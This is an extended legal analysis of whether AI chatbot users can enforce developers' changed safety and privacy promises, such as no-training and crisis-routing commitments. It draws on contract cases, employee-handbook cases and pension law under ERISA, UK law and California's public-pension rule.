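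Suppose the subscriber's developer emailed her about the new training rule on 1 June and she kept using the chatbot after 1 July. The developer has a decent argument that she accepted the rule for chats from July onwards. Her best reply is that she had no real choice. In a passage from *Shea v. Household Bank*, a 2003 California decision, reproduced by the legal-research company Alexi, the judges explained that they had upheld an amendment in an earlier case because the customer could have avoided the new term by closing his account and paying off the balance. The subscriber can also leave, but she has paid until December, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms both make payments generally non-refundable. If her developer's terms do the same, refusing the change costs her $120. A court could reasonably treat her continued use as weaker evidence of agreement than a monthly subscriber's.

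The developer's position is weakest for the chats she wrote between January and June. She supplied them while the promise stood, and the developer has already been paid for those months. Bank of America tried to impose its clause on past as well as future transactions and failed, and Blockbuster's lack of protection for existing disputes counted against it. Neither case concerned training data, but both suggest that a court would want much clearer agreement than a few more weeks of use before it let the developer apply the withdrawal to those earlier chats.

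### Policies outside the terms

The crisis promise was in a blog post, so the subscriber has to show that the post became part of the contract. A company can make another document part of its agreement by referring to it clearly enough, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. OpenAI includes its Service Terms in this way. It tells users to read its Privacy Policy but states that the policy "does not form part of these Terms". If the subscriber's developer had excluded its privacy policy in the same way and put the training promise in that policy, she would have found it much harder to show that the promise was part of the contract.

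The documents that developers incorporate into their consumer terms mostly restrict users. Anthropic's terms include its Acceptable Use Policy, which lists what people may not do with Claude. OpenAI requires users to follow its usage policies and any other "documentation, guidelines, or policies" that it makes available. These consumer terms do not incorporate the companies' safety frameworks, and Anthropic describes its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy as "designed to evolve". A user can therefore lose her account for breaking a developer's policies, but she usually has no contract claim if the developer breaks its own safety framework.

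An entire-agreement clause, which declares that the written document contains the parties' whole deal, makes it still harder to treat the blog post as part of the contract. OpenAI's version replaces "any prior or contemporaneous agreements", apart from service-specific terms. California's parol evidence rule generally bars either side from using earlier promises to add to or contradict a final written agreement. Daily Journal's *Parol evidence after Riverisland* calls such a clause "highly persuasive" evidence that the writing was meant to be final.

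The rule covers only promises made before or at the time of the agreement, so a blog post published in March would fall outside it, although the subscriber would still have to show that the post changed her contract. The rule also does not protect fraud. In *Riverisland Cold Storage v. Fresno-Madera etc. Credit* (2013), the Supreme Court of California overturned a 1935 precedent and allowed people to prove that the other side had lied about what a written contract contained. A developer that announced a safeguard while intending to drop it could not rely on its entire-agreement clause for protection. That intention is hard to prove, since a developer that dropped a safeguard in June may well have meant to keep it when it made the promise in January.

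Google's general terms have no entire-agreement clause, and Google describes its Safety Center, Transparency Center and similar resources as helping "to set expectations" about its services. A user might reasonably take that as an invitation to rely on them, but Google limits its liability to breaches of the terms and the service-specific terms, so the description does little to support a contract claim.

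Courts had reached similar conclusions about published policies long before chatbots. Northwest Airlines gave passenger records to NASA for security research after the September 2001 attacks, and passengers sued, citing the airline's privacy policy. In *Dyer v. Northwest Airlines* (2004), a federal court in North Dakota held that broad statements of company policy do not generally create contracts, and added that the passengers had not claimed to have read the policy. The subscriber has a stronger position if she can show she read the blog post, and the promise in it is more specific than most privacy policies of the time.

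### An offer accepted by using the service

A company can also make a contract with people it has never dealt with individually. In a unilateral contract, one side promises something in return for an act, and the other accepts by doing it. The classic example is the English case *Carlill v. Carbolic Smoke Ball* (1892). A manufacturer advertised that it would pay £100 to anyone who caught influenza after using its smoke ball three times a day for two weeks, and that it had put £1,000 in a bank to show it was serious. Mrs Carlill used the ball as directed, caught influenza and claimed the £100. The court held that the advertisement was an offer to the world, which she had accepted by using the ball.

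The subscriber could describe the blog post in the same way, as an offer to route crisis conversations to a cautious model for anyone who subscribed. "Always" is a definite word, and subscribing benefits the developer. She would have to show that she knew about the post when she paid, because a person can't accept an offer she has never heard of. The developer would say it was describing its product and had asked for nothing in return. The Carbolic company, by contrast, had made its intentions unusually plain by naming a sum and depositing the money. A frontier safety framework is much harder to describe as an offer, since a developer that promises to hold back a dangerous model is not asking the reader to do anything.

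The closest match to a published safety policy is probably the employee handbook. An employer writes it alone, issues it to all workers, uses it to describe how the company will treat them, and revises it every few years. American employers can usually dismiss workers at any time for almost any reason, but many state courts have enforced promises of job security in handbooks. They reason that the employer offered the security to encourage workers to stay, and that the workers accepted by staying. Courts have split over whether employers can later withdraw these promises.

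In 1986 the telephone company Pacific Bell told its managers that if they continued to meet its expectations, it would retrain and reassign them even if it eliminated their jobs. It said it would keep the policy as long as no change materially affected its business plan. In October 1991 it announced that the policy would end the following April, because it wanted more flexibility. Sixty former managers sued, and in *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000) the Supreme Court of California sided with the company by four votes to three. It held that an employer may end a policy of indefinite duration after a reasonable time, on reasonable notice, and without interfering with vested benefits, meaning those workers have already earned. The dissenting judges objected that Pacific Bell had said when it could end the policy, and had not shown that such a change had occurred.

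Courts in Arizona and Illinois reached the opposite conclusion in 1999. ITT, an industrial company, had promised in its handbook to lay off its longest-serving workers last. It later issued a new handbook that reserved the right to change its policies, and in 1993 it began choosing whom to lay off by ability and performance. In *Demasse v. ITT*, the Supreme Court of Arizona held that if seniority protection had become part of the workers' contracts, ITT could remove it only by making a new offer, obtaining their agreement and giving them something new in exchange. Their continuing to work was not enough. The Supreme Court of Illinois reached a similar result in *Doyle v. Holy Cross Hospital*, where a hospital had added a disclaimer to its handbook years after promising nurses protection in layoffs.

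The courts disagree about whether a worker who stays after a policy changes has accepted the change. The California majority treated each further day of work as given in return for the current policy, so a worker who stayed after fair notice had accepted the new one. The Arizona court held that the worker had already accepted the original promise and had a right to keep it. Otherwise she could object only by resigning, and would lose the job security she was trying to protect. The California majority did not want an employer to be bound indefinitely by a policy it had adopted in better times, while the Arizona court was concerned that a company could attract loyalty with a promise and then withdraw it when it first cost money. An employer that wants flexibility can reserve it before anyone relies on the promise.

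That last point works against AI users, even in Arizona. ITT and Holy Cross added their reservations later, but the large AI developers' terms include amendment clauses from the day a user signs up. An Arizona court might well treat the power to change the terms as part of the original bargain. The handbook cases are therefore most useful for promises that developers publish elsewhere without reserving that power, including the subscriber's blog post.

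Under *Asmus*, her developer could stop offering crisis routing if it had kept the promise for a reasonable time and gave reasonable notice. She can argue that a reasonable time is at least the year she paid for, since the developer took her money on the strength of the promise. The developer can answer that employees build their working lives around a handbook, while a chatbot subscriber can switch to a competitor in an afternoon. No court seems to have settled this for a software subscription. But if the developer deleted the post on 1 July without telling anyone, it would fail both the *Asmus* test and the stricter one.

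### Reliance without a contract

Promissory estoppel is the fallback if the blog post was not an offer or the subscriber gave nothing in exchange for it. In California she must show a clear promise, actual reliance that was reasonable and foreseeable, and a resulting injury. The crisis promise is clear, but reliance and injury are harder to show.

Paying the $240 counts as reliance only if the promise affected her decision to pay. Suppose she had three months left on a subscription to a rival chatbot and cancelled it without a refund because she had read the post and wanted the crisis protection. That would be reliance, and the developer should have foreseen it, since companies publish such posts partly to win customers. By July, though, she has had six months of the protection she switched for, so the court could limit any remedy. Someone who signed up a week before the withdrawal would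 have a stronger claim.

The developer would argue that no sensible person relies on a blog post when the terms permit changes to the service at any time. This is a serious argument, but the terms may not fully support it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google warn users at length against relying on the system's output, for example as medical or legal advice, but those warnings do not mention relying on the companies' own announcements about their safeguards.

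*Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009) is a helpful comparison. Cecilia Barnes's former boyfriend had posted fake Yahoo profiles of her containing nude photographs and her contact details, and strangers were arriving at her workplace. After Barnes had complained for months, a Yahoo director phoned and told her that she would personally take the matter to the responsible division, which would deal with it. Barnes said she relied on this, but two more months passed without action. The Ninth Circuit allowed her promissory estoppel claim to proceed despite the federal law that shields websites from liability for what others post.

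The judges distinguished a personal assurance of this kind from a general policy of monitoring content, which would not create an obligation. They also observed that a company could easily avoid liability by disclaiming any intention to be bound. The subscriber's blog post falls somewhere in between, being specific in what it promises but addressed to everyone. She would be much closer to Barnes if a support agent had written to her in February to confirm that her crisis conversations would always go to the cautious model. (Developers' support agents are now often chatbots, and developers would no doubt dispute whether a chatbot can make such a promise for them.)

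### People described in a code

Many safety policies concern people who have no agreement with the developer, such as the potential victims of an attack that a model helps to plan. The law sometimes lets an outsider enforce a contract that other people made for her benefit. *Doe v. Wal-Mart* (2009) shows how limited this right is. Wal-Mart's supply contracts included a code of conduct covering pay, hours, child labour and similar matters. Workers at factories in China, Bangladesh and elsewhere alleged that suppliers had broken the code, and that Wal-Mart had not monitored the suppliers as it publicly claimed.

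The Ninth Circuit rejected the claim. The suppliers had made promises to Wal-Mart, which had reserved the right to inspect their factories but had not promised the suppliers that it would. The workers therefore had no promise by Wal-Mart to enforce, however accurately the code described them.

An AI developer is often in Wal-Mart's position. It requires businesses that build on its model to protect children, for example, and keeps the power to cut them off. A child harmed by one of those businesses' chatbots would have trouble showing that this power creates a duty to use it. Even when a developer makes a promise in a contract, an outsider suing under California law must show that a motivating purpose of the contract was to benefit people like her, a requirement the state's highest court set in 2019. Google's terms also expressly deny rights to third parties. The voluntary White House commitments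 are an even weaker basis for such a claim.

### What business customers can obtain

Business buyers can address most of these difficulties by writing into the contract what the supplier may not reduce. Cloud companies have long accepted such clauses for data security. Google's standard data processing addendum for cloud customers lets it update its security measures only if the changes do not materially reduce the security of the service. Salesforce, which sells business software, promises not to materially decrease overall security during a subscription term. An archived version of Google's *Gemini Business Additional Terms of Service* applied Google's addendum to what customers typed into its AI product.

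These clauses let a provider replace one form of encryption with a better one, or drop a redundant check, without asking every customer for permission. Words such as "material" and "overall" also allow it to weaken one measure while strengthening another, which may cause disputes. But the contract gives the customer a fixed baseline and a definite period during which it applies. Under *Asmus*, someone relying on a published policy would have neither.

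Standard security clauses protect data, however, so a company whose supplier kept its encryption intact but stopped routing crisis conversations to a cautious model would probably find no breach. A clinic that wants crisis routing protected would have to negotiate an explicit clause, such as "the provider will not materially weaken the crisis safeguards in Schedule 2 during the term". If the subscriber's employer had bought the chatbot for its staff under such a clause, it could have objected on 1 July that the developer was in breach, whether or not anyone had read the blog post.

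## How pension law separates earned benefits from future ones

A worker may take a job partly for a pension that she won't draw for decades, and her employer may want to cut it long before then. In the contract cases, customers and employees had the strongest claims to what they had already earned, but the courts rarely had to calculate how much that was. Pension cases require that calculation. Judges and legislators separate accrued rights, which the worker has earned by work already done, from future accrual, which she would earn only by working longer under the old terms.

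### Ten years at one-sixtieth

Suppose a scheme pays a yearly pension of 1/60 of salary for each year worked, and a worker has earned $60,000 a year for ten years. Each year has added $1,000, so she has built up a pension of $10,000 a year. The employer then cuts the rate to 1/80. If the cut applies only to later work, each further year adds $750, and after another ten years her pension is $17,500. That is $2,500 a year less than she expected, but she keeps the $10,000 she had already earned.

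The employer could save more by applying 1/80 to all twenty years and still guarantee that nobody gets less than she had earned by the day of the change. Even with this guarantee, she would have to work for more than three years after the change before her pension rose at all, because thirteen years at 1/80 come to only $9,750. Pension specialists call this "wear away".

| How the employer applies the cut | Her pension after twenty years |
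|---|---|
| No cut, 1/60 throughout | $20,000 |
| 1/60 for the first ten years, 1/80 for the next ten | $17,500 |
| The greater of the $10,000 already earned and 1/80 for all twenty years | $15,000 |

The example assumes her salary stays flat. A US employer can generally also stop later pay rises from increasing the pension for earlier years. US law therefore protects the $10,000, but not a right to 1/60 of whatever she earns at 65.

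### Earned benefits and notice under ERISA

The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) governs the pensions of private employers in the United States. It does not oblige an employer to offer a pension, but it limits how an employer can change one. The central rule, section 204(g), bars an employer from amending a plan to reduce a worker's accrued benefit. It has few exceptions, mainly for substantial business hardship and for certain failed plans that several employers fund together. Govinfo's *Title 29—Labor* contains the full text.

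Under ERISA, "accrued" and "vested" mean different things, though judges sometimes use them interchangeably. A benefit accrues as the worker earns it, and it vests when she can no longer lose it by leaving. If a plan requires five years' service before benefits vest, a worker who resigns after three may lose the $3,000-a-year pension she has accrued. But even before the pension vests, her employer can't amend the plan to take it away.

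Section 204(g) also protects how and when workers can draw their pensions. An employer that removes an early retirement option, or a form of payment such as a lump sum, generally has to keep it for benefits that workers earned before the change. Workers who have not yet qualified for early retirement keep the option for their past service if they later meet the old conditions. Parker, a federal appeals judge in New York, wrote an opinion extending this to people who had already left the job but could still qualify without going back to work. The Treasury can let employers remove minor features that make a plan burdensome to run, provided workers lose almost nothing.

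Future accrual has much weaker protection. Under section 204(h), an employer that significantly reduces the rate at which workers will earn benefits must notify each affected worker a reasonable time before the change takes effect. The notice must be clear enough for the average plan member and contain enough information for her to understand how the change will affect her. Workers have no right to refuse the change, but they can save more, bargain, or look for another job.

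If the employer intentionally fails to give notice of a cut, or fails to give most workers most of the information, the workers are entitled to the greater of the old benefits and the new ones. The worker in the example would keep earning 1/60 a year despite the amendment, and would end up with $20,000 instead of $17,500.

### New conditions on old benefits

A pension plan can make a pension worth less without changing the amount. Thomas Heinz, a construction worker in central Illinois, took early retirement in 1996 on a full pension. His plan would suspend the pension if he took another job as a construction worker, but it allowed him to work as a supervisor, so he did that and kept drawing his pension. In 1998 the plan extended the ban to any job in the construction industry, and it stopped paying Heinz when he kept working as a supervisor. In *Central Laborers' Pension Fund v. Heinz* (2004),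 the US Supreme Court unanimously held that the amendment violated section 204(g).

The plan argued that it had not reduced Heinz's pension, because a pension of $100 a month was still $100 a month while payments were suspended. The Court pointed out that this reading would let a plan suspend payments forever without breaking the rule. Heinz had earned his pension under terms that let him supplement it by working as a supervisor, and a pension he could draw only by giving up that work was worth less. The Court found that the loss occurred when the plan imposed the new condition, whether or not it ever stopped a particular retiree's payments.

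The plan had a legitimate purpose, since Congress had allowed such suspensions partly because retirees with pensions could afford to undercut the wages of people still working. The Court objected only to the timing of the condition. If the plan had banned supervisory work from the beginning, the ban would have been one of the terms on which Heinz earned his pension. In 1998 the plan could still have applied the wider ban to pensions that members earned through later work.

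The formal regulations of the tax authority, the IRS, prohibited new conditions on earned benefits, but its staff manual allowed this kind, and the government told the Court that officials had routinely approved such amendments. The Court followed the regulations. Four of the nine justices joined on the assumption that officials could still issue new regulations expressly allowing wider bans, so the ruling on this kind of condition is a little less solid than the unanimous vote suggests.

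### Health benefits and reservation clauses

ERISA's protection for earned pensions does not extend to "welfare" benefits such as health insurance, even for retired workers. The US Supreme Court explained in *Curtiss-Wright Corp. v. Schoonejongen* (1995) that employers are generally free to change or end these plans "for any reason at any time".

Curtiss-Wright, a manufacturer, had voluntarily provided health cover to retirees from its plant in Wood-Ridge, New Jersey, for many years. In early 1983 it issued a new summary of the plan, under which retirees would lose their cover if their plant closed. Later that year it announced that it would close Wood-Ridge and wrote to the retirees to end their cover. The new provision's two main drafters testified that they thought they were only clarifying the plan, but the trial court found that they had changed it significantly.

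The company relied on a clause reserving the right of "The Company" to amend the plan at any time. ERISA requires every plan to have an amendment procedure, and the lower courts thought this clause too vague to count as one because it did not identify who within the company could act. The trial court ordered the company to pay $2,681,086 in back benefits. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the clause did count, because ordinary company law already determines who can act for a company.

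The Supreme Court still sent the case back for the lower court to determine whether people with the authority to amend the plan had approved the new provision. An employer that reserves a power must use it in the way it has described, so a more detailed procedure gives the employer more requirements to follow.

Without a reservation clause, disputes are often about how long a promise was meant to last. Willamette Law Online's *M&G Polymers USA, LLC v. Tackett* (2015) summarises a case about a union agreement under which an employer would pay the full cost of retirees' health care, with the terms open to renegotiation after three years. In 2006 the employer asked retirees from its plant in Apple Grove, West Virginia, to contribute. The federal appeals court for the region had presumed since 1983 that such benefits last for life. The court thought the union was unlikely to have agreed to full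 payment "if the company could unilaterally change the level of contribution", according to ThinkAdvisor's *Supreme Court Rules Against Retirees in Benefits Case* (2015).

The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the appeals court's presumption and told courts to apply ordinary contract law, under which obligations usually end when the agreement does. The presumption was understandable, because retirees have already done all their work for the employer and can't withhold it when the terms get worse. The Court also refused to treat retiree health benefits as delayed pay for past work. Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Rejects Sixth Circuit's Approach to Retiree Medical Benefits* explains that a court may not infer a lifetime promise merely because the contract is silent about duration.

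The retirees could still win by showing that the parties meant the benefits to last. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for four justices, stressed that workers do not need "clear and express" words to prove this and that courts can look at evidence such as the bargaining history when a contract is ambiguous, according to ABA Journal's *6th Circuit botched contract law by favoring retiree benefits*. Three years later, the Supreme Court corrected the same appeals court again. According to Willamette Law Online (2018), that court had used its old presumption to find agreements ambiguous, which would have let in the outside evidence.

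An employer may not use its freedom over health benefits to take back a pension. One union amended its health plan to cover a member only if he did not take a benefit he had already earned under the pension plan. Judge Smith of the federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that this was an illegal cut to the pension, even though the amendment was to the health plan and health cover is not itself protected from cuts in this way.

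### When the summary is wrong

Few workers read their pension plan itself; most read a summary, which may describe the plan badly. In 1998 the insurer CIGNA replaced its traditional pension with individual accounts and converted the benefits that employees had already earned into an opening deposit. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *CIGNA Corp. v. Amara* (2011), the trial court found that CIGNA had told employees that the deposit represented the full value of what they had earned and that the company would not save money by the change. The change saved CIGNA $10 million a year, although the company later said that it had spent the savings on other benefits. Janice Amara had earned the right to $1,833 a month from age 55, but her deposit would have bought her only $900 a month at that age.

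CIGNA also promised each employee the greater of the pension she had already earned and the value of her new account. This arrangement, shown in the last row of the table, produced the same wear away. The employees who sued needed six to ten more years of work to get back to where they had been. CIGNA did not provide the individual comparisons that employees asked for, and according to an internal document, it deliberately focused on not giving "before and after samples".

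The trial court rewrote the guarantee so that employees would receive the pension they had earned under the old plan plus whatever CIGNA's later contributions produced, instead of the greater of the two amounts. In the Supreme Court's example, an employee with seven years' service and an average salary of $100,000 had earned $11,667 a year. He would now keep all of it and add to it from the first day of the new plan. Congress has since required employers to add the two amounts in this way when they convert traditional pensions into plans of this kind. The trial court had also considered cancelling the new plan for lack of proper notice, but it thought that CIGNA had already validly frozen the old plan, so cancellation would have left the employees with no pension for their later years of work.

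The government argued that the employees could enforce the summaries as terms of the plan. The Supreme Court rejected this, partly because companies would then write the summaries in legal language, which would defeat their purpose. It also held that the part of ERISA that lets workers claim benefits due under a plan allows courts to enforce the plan's terms but not to change them.

The employees still had a route to relief, because another part of ERISA allows "appropriate equitable relief", meaning the flexible remedies that English-style courts developed for cases where strict legal rules would be unjust. The Court identified three that resembled what the trial judge had done:

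- Reformation rewrites a document to correct fraud or mistake, and does not always require proof that the employee relied on what she was told.
- Estoppel holds the company to its statement but, like promissory estoppel, requires proof of reliance.
- Surcharge makes a trustee, or someone in a similar position, pay for a loss caused by a breach of duty. The employee must prove actual harm, though not reliance.

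Justices Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas agreed only with the result and did not join this discussion of remedies. The trial court later ordered the same relief under the equitable provision, and an appeals court upheld it in 2014. The case strongly supports a worker whose employer misdescribes a change, but it offers less support to an ordinary customer, because surcharge depends on the trustee-like duties of the person who runs a pension plan.

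### Consent or equal value in the UK

British law starts from the same distinction but gives employers and trustees more ways to rearrange earned benefits. Section 67 of the *Pensions Act 1995* originally barred a scheme from using its amendment power in ways that "would or might" affect accrued rights unless the scheme met certification or member-consent requirements. Parliament replaced the section with a more detailed one in 2004.

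The current rules are stricter for more drastic changes. A scheme needs written consent from every member who might be affected to reduce a pension already in payment, or to turn a promised pension into a pot of money whose value depends on contributions and investment returns. Aberdeen Adviser's *Changing employee pension rights* explains that for other changes that might harm earned rights, the trustees can get either written consent or a statement of actuarial equivalence. In that statement, an actuary, a specialist in valuing long-term financial promises, confirms that the member's rights are worth at least as much after the change as before. The trustees must also approve the change and report it to members.

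Suppose the worker's $10,000 pension would rise by a fixed 3% a year after she retires. With an actuary's statement, a British scheme could switch her to a higher starting pension with smaller rises without her consent. She might object, particularly if she expects to live to 100. The British rule mostly protects the pension's overall value. ERISA is stricter about form, since removing an optional form of payment can itself count as a cut.

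A change that breaks section 67 is voidable, so it stands unless someone with the power to set it aside does so. The section does not cover public service schemes or schemes with fewer than two members, according to The Pensions Regulator's *Modification of subsisting rights*. It also does not cover future accrual, so a scheme can cut its accrual rate from 1/60 to 1/80 for later years if its own rules allow it. Employers with at least 50 employees generally have to consult workers for 60 days before making such a cut.

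### California's rule for public employees

ERISA does not cover state and local government pensions. California courts protect these pensions under the state constitution's ban on laws that impair contracts, which gives workers much more generous protection than ERISA does.

The rule began with a firefighter named Kern, who had served the city of Long Beach for 19 years and 11 months when the city abolished its pension. The city's charter had promised the pension after twenty years, so on a strict view Kern had earned nothing. The Supreme Court of California held in 1947 that a pension was part of the pay he had been promised and that the city could not destroy it, as *Cal Fire*, an article in the *Benefits Law Journal*, recounts.

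Kern's case shows a weakness in dividing benefits into earned and unearned, because whoever writes the formula decides when benefits are earned. For private employers, ERISA limits how far a plan can push accrual into later years. Under one of its three permitted tests, the rate for any later year can't be more than a third higher than the rate for an earlier one. A plan that pays 1/80 for the early years could therefore pay no more than 1/60 for the later ones, and no plan could leave all accrual to the twentieth year.

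California's courts went further and protected the formula itself. Under the California Rule, a public employee has a vested right to the pension terms from the start of employment (Youril and Berliner 2020, *California Supreme Court Leaves The California Rule Largely Intact*). A government that makes those terms worse must generally offer comparable new advantages. If the worker in the example were a Californian public employee, a cut to 1/80 for her next ten years would generally have to be offset, for instance by lower contributions from her pay.

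The case for this rule is that people accept lower salaries in return for a pension and can't easily reverse that decision mid-career. The case against it is that a government can't undo a generous formula for existing workers even when it can no longer afford it, so the savings have to come from new employees or other services. Both arguments have force, but the rule is unusually protective. The same court let Pacific Bell end its job-security policy after reasonable notice.

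The court has since narrowed the rule slightly. In 2019 it held that the legislature could abolish an option that had let public employees buy up to five extra years of pension credit. Chief Justice Cantil-Sakauye wrote in *Cal Fire Local 2881 v. California Public Employees' Retirement System* that the constitution protects a benefit if the legislature clearly meant to create a contractual right, or if the nature of the benefit implies one, as with a pension. The option met neither test, partly because it was not delayed pay for the employees' work. The court left open whether governments could change benefits tied to work that employees have not yet done, according to Renne Public Law Group's *California Supreme Court Clarifies Law on Vested Pension Rights*.

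The 2020 case concerned "pension spiking", in which employees inflate the pay used to calculate their pension. Suppose a worker with thirty years' service has a pension worth 1/60 of her final year's pay for each year worked. If she cashes in $6,000 of unused leave in that final year and the scheme counts it as salary, her pension rises by $3,000 a year for life. A 2013 reform tightened the definition of pensionable pay for existing employees as well as new ones, and employees in Alameda and other counties sued.

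The court upheld the reform but refused to abandon the California Rule, as At the Lectern's *Supreme Court validates some steps to limit public pension liability* (2020) reports. A government can withhold comparable new advantages if it has a good reason connected with the proper working of the pension system. The reason here was strong, because compensating employees for losing a loophole would have let the abuse continue. Hanson Bridgett's *California Supreme Court Upholds Pension Reform Changes As Constitutional* (2020) adds that the court left room for future changes that respond to substantiated threats to a system's viability. A government that only wanted to spend less would struggle to use this fairly narrow exception.

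### Four questions about a cut

Pension cases depend on what the worker had earned, which years of service earned it, what power the employer had to change it, and what notice the employer gave. Suppose the worker in the first example has a private employer in the United States, and her plan lets her draw a full pension from 60. After her tenth year, the employer announces that the rate will fall to 1/80 and that full pensions will start at 65. It also announces that it is closing its retiree health plan, under a clause that lets it do so at any time.

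The employee had earned $10,000 a year starting at 60, because the early start is part of the benefit. If she works for ten more years, she earns a separate $7,500 a year starting at 65. Keeping track of both is inconvenient for the employer, but otherwise it could change the pension she earned for work she has already done.

If the health plan's amendment clause is valid and the right people approved the closure, she probably has no claim under ERISA. The same clause could not reduce the $10,000, however broad its wording, because section 204(g) overrides it. The employer can lower the rate for later years only if the plan allows amendments and the employer follows its own procedure.

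Notice would not make a cut to the $10,000 lawful, even if every worker read and understood it. Notice matters most for the benefits she has not yet earned. If the employer deliberately hid the new rate and the later starting age, she could keep building up a pension at the old rate of 1/60, payable in full from age 60, as if the employer had never amended the plan.

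## What an AI user can be said to have earned

No court seems to have applied pension law to an AI service, and no published author seems to have made the comparison. The argument that AI users have accrued rights therefore relies on an analogy with the pension cases, and a judge would be free to reject it.

The nearest published argument, Lange's *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026), starts from the duties of trustees, who manage property for someone else's benefit. Lange argues that a developer whose assistant invites long-term reliance owes its users similar duties. In Lange's view, developers have wide latitude when they first design a system but "no authority to impose new designs on users who enrolled in earlier ones". This goes further than US pension law, which lets a private employer change the terms for an existing worker's future service. Lange makes exceptions for legal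 compliance, preventing abuse, and protecting children and third parties, provided the safety reason is the real one. Lange mainly discusses how companies should organise their decisions, and says little about what one user could win in court.

The four pension questions (benefit, period, power to change, notice) are narrower, and for AI users the answers vary a lot depending on what they claim.

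### Chats written under a no-training promise

The subscriber wrote six months of chats while her developer promised never to train on them. By 1 July she had done everything the promise required, just as the worker with ten years' service had earned her $10,000 a year. The promise covered each chat as soon as she wrote it, so the withdrawal should affect only chats from July onwards.

In one respect the subscriber is better placed than the worker, who needs her employer to pay her something. The subscriber gave the developer her messages to get answers, and the developer can keep its promise by not using them for anything else.

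The user's claim is weakest where the developer has the power to amend its terms. ERISA overrides amendment clauses for earned pensions, but no US statute does so for chatbot conversations in general. She therefore needs a court to read the clause narrowly, as a California court did when Bank of America tried to change the terms of past transactions. Hers is still probably the strongest claim of its kind that an AI user can make.

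Giving notice would not help the developer much. Suppose it had emailed her on 1 June to say that from July it would train on all stored chats, and that she could delete any she wanted to protect. She could then keep the protection only by giving up the conversations. In *Heinz*, the retired construction worker's pension was worth less once he had to stop working as a supervisor to draw it. Similarly, her conversations are worth less if she has to delete them to keep them out of training.

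Anthropic avoided most of this problem in 2025, when it began training on consumers' chats unless they opted out. Under Anthropic's *updates to our consumer terms*, a new five-year retention period applied only to new or resumed chats. Old conversations also stayed out of training unless the user resumed them, according to AlternativeTo's *Anthropic will now start using users' chat transcripts*. A smaller problem remained with resumed chats, because a user who had not opted out would have brought a long conversation from the previous winter under the new terms by reopening it to ask one more question.

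### A term the user has already paid for

A worker earns her pension a year at a time, but the subscriber paid for the whole year on 1 January. Because the developer already had her money for July to December when it changed its promises, those months are closer to an earned benefit than to future accrual, even though they were still to come.

What she bought with that money is less clear. Her access and its price are fairly secure until December, but the developer could invoke its power to change features to withdraw the safeguards. That power resembles the clause Curtiss-Wright used to end its retirees' health cover, and a court might give it the same effect. But if the court read it as covering everything she had paid for, she would have bought a year of whatever the developer chose to supply.

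Several subscribers have sued over reductions in service rather than in safeguards. In Law360's *Perplexity AI Limits Research Tool's Functions, Users Claim*, two users allege that Perplexity, an AI search company, lured customers into fixed-term contracts and then "dramatically" cut what they could use midway through, without notice. Varona (2026), in *Anthropic Users Want Payback For 'Degraded' Claude Service*, reports a subscriber's claim that Anthropic owes its paying customers for reduced access and for backend decisions that made Claude worse. Tate (2026), in *Anthropic users are taking the company to court over Max subscription terms*, describes a later complaint accusing the company of misleadingly advertising how much customers could use its top-tier plan.

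Anthropic has answered claims of this kind by telling a California federal judge that subscribers are ignoring the wording of its promises. Judging by the title of Law360's *Anthropic Says It 'Never Promised' Fixed Claude Usage Rates*, its position is that it never offered a fixed amount of use. If that is right, those subscribers had not earned a fixed amount, however much they paid. The invented subscriber would have a stronger claim on this point, because her developer said that crisis conversations "always" go to the cautious model, but the developer's power to change features would still count against her.

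A monthly subscriber has a much smaller claim, since she has paid for at most a few weeks beyond the day of the change.

### Memories and custom assistants

Many chatbots store notes about users between conversations, and some let users build custom assistants with standing instructions. Lange (2026), in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, distinguishes the record of a relationship with a chatbot from the model that replies. The record can survive when the company replaces the model overnight.

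The user has a good argument that what she has already stored under a privacy promise should stay under it, for the same reasons that her chats should. She also has a fair argument for a copy, because she would lose months of work if she left without one. Lange recommends that developers let users take their history with them where the technology allows. A copy may be less useful than it sounds, though, because notes written for one chatbot may not work well in another.

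Her claim to the same model is weak, even if she values it more than the notes. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that about 200 people held a funeral in San Francisco in August 2025 for Claude 3, whose models Anthropic had withdrawn. Anthropic's *deprecation commitments* describe a pilot support page for users moving to a new model. They also say the company is exploring whether to keep select models available, but that does not give users a right to those models.

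Users can also build their own safeguards into a custom assistant. Suppose a man recovering from a gambling problem instructs his assistant never to discuss betting odds, and an update makes it ignore that instruction. He has lost a protection he worked to create, and Lange's trustee argument would give him grounds to object. For a claim in contract law, he would still need a promise from the developer that the assistant would keep following his instructions.

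### Software built on a model's safeguards

Businesses sometimes choose a model for its safeguards. A company that makes a homework app for children, for example, might rely on the model provider's filter for sexual content instead of building its own. If the provider loosens the filter, the company has to replace it quickly or take the app down.

The company has relied on the filter, much as a worker might take on a mortgage because she expects her pension to keep growing at the old rate, but it has not earned the filter's continued existence. Adapting to a developer's changes can take substantial work. Reflexivity, which makes software for investment analysis, estimates that each move to a new model takes at least one to two person-weeks of testing. Replacing a lost safeguard could easily take longer, since the company would have to build the replacement as well as test it.

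Notice is therefore the most useful protection for a business. *The model deprecation cliff* (2026), an engineer's blog post on tianpan.co, lists the notice developers gave before retiring models and interfaces. OpenAI gave a year for its Assistants interface and six months for some old GPT-4 versions, while Anthropic gave two months for Sonnet 3.5. Two months leaves ample time for two weeks of testing but little for building a children's content filter. These periods apply to retirements, though, and a provider may be able to loosen a filter without retiring anything.

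Software customers have no general rule like ERISA's penalty for hiding a pension cut, so they need to write the notice period into their contracts.

### Whether a safeguard will last another year

Users' weakest claim is to a safeguard still being there next year, because they have earned almost none of that future benefit yet. The closest authority is *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), in which the California Supreme Court rejected managers' argument that a job-security policy had given them a vested benefit "like an accrued bonus or a pension". The court found that no court had treated such a policy as vested for private-sector employees. It also cited a Michigan decision that vested rights do not extend to obligations created by written policies for a general workforce. A published safety policy is a similar document addressed to even more people.

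Pacific Bell still had to follow its policy while the policy was in force. So if the crisis promise binds the subscriber's developer at all, the developer has to keep it every day until the withdrawal.

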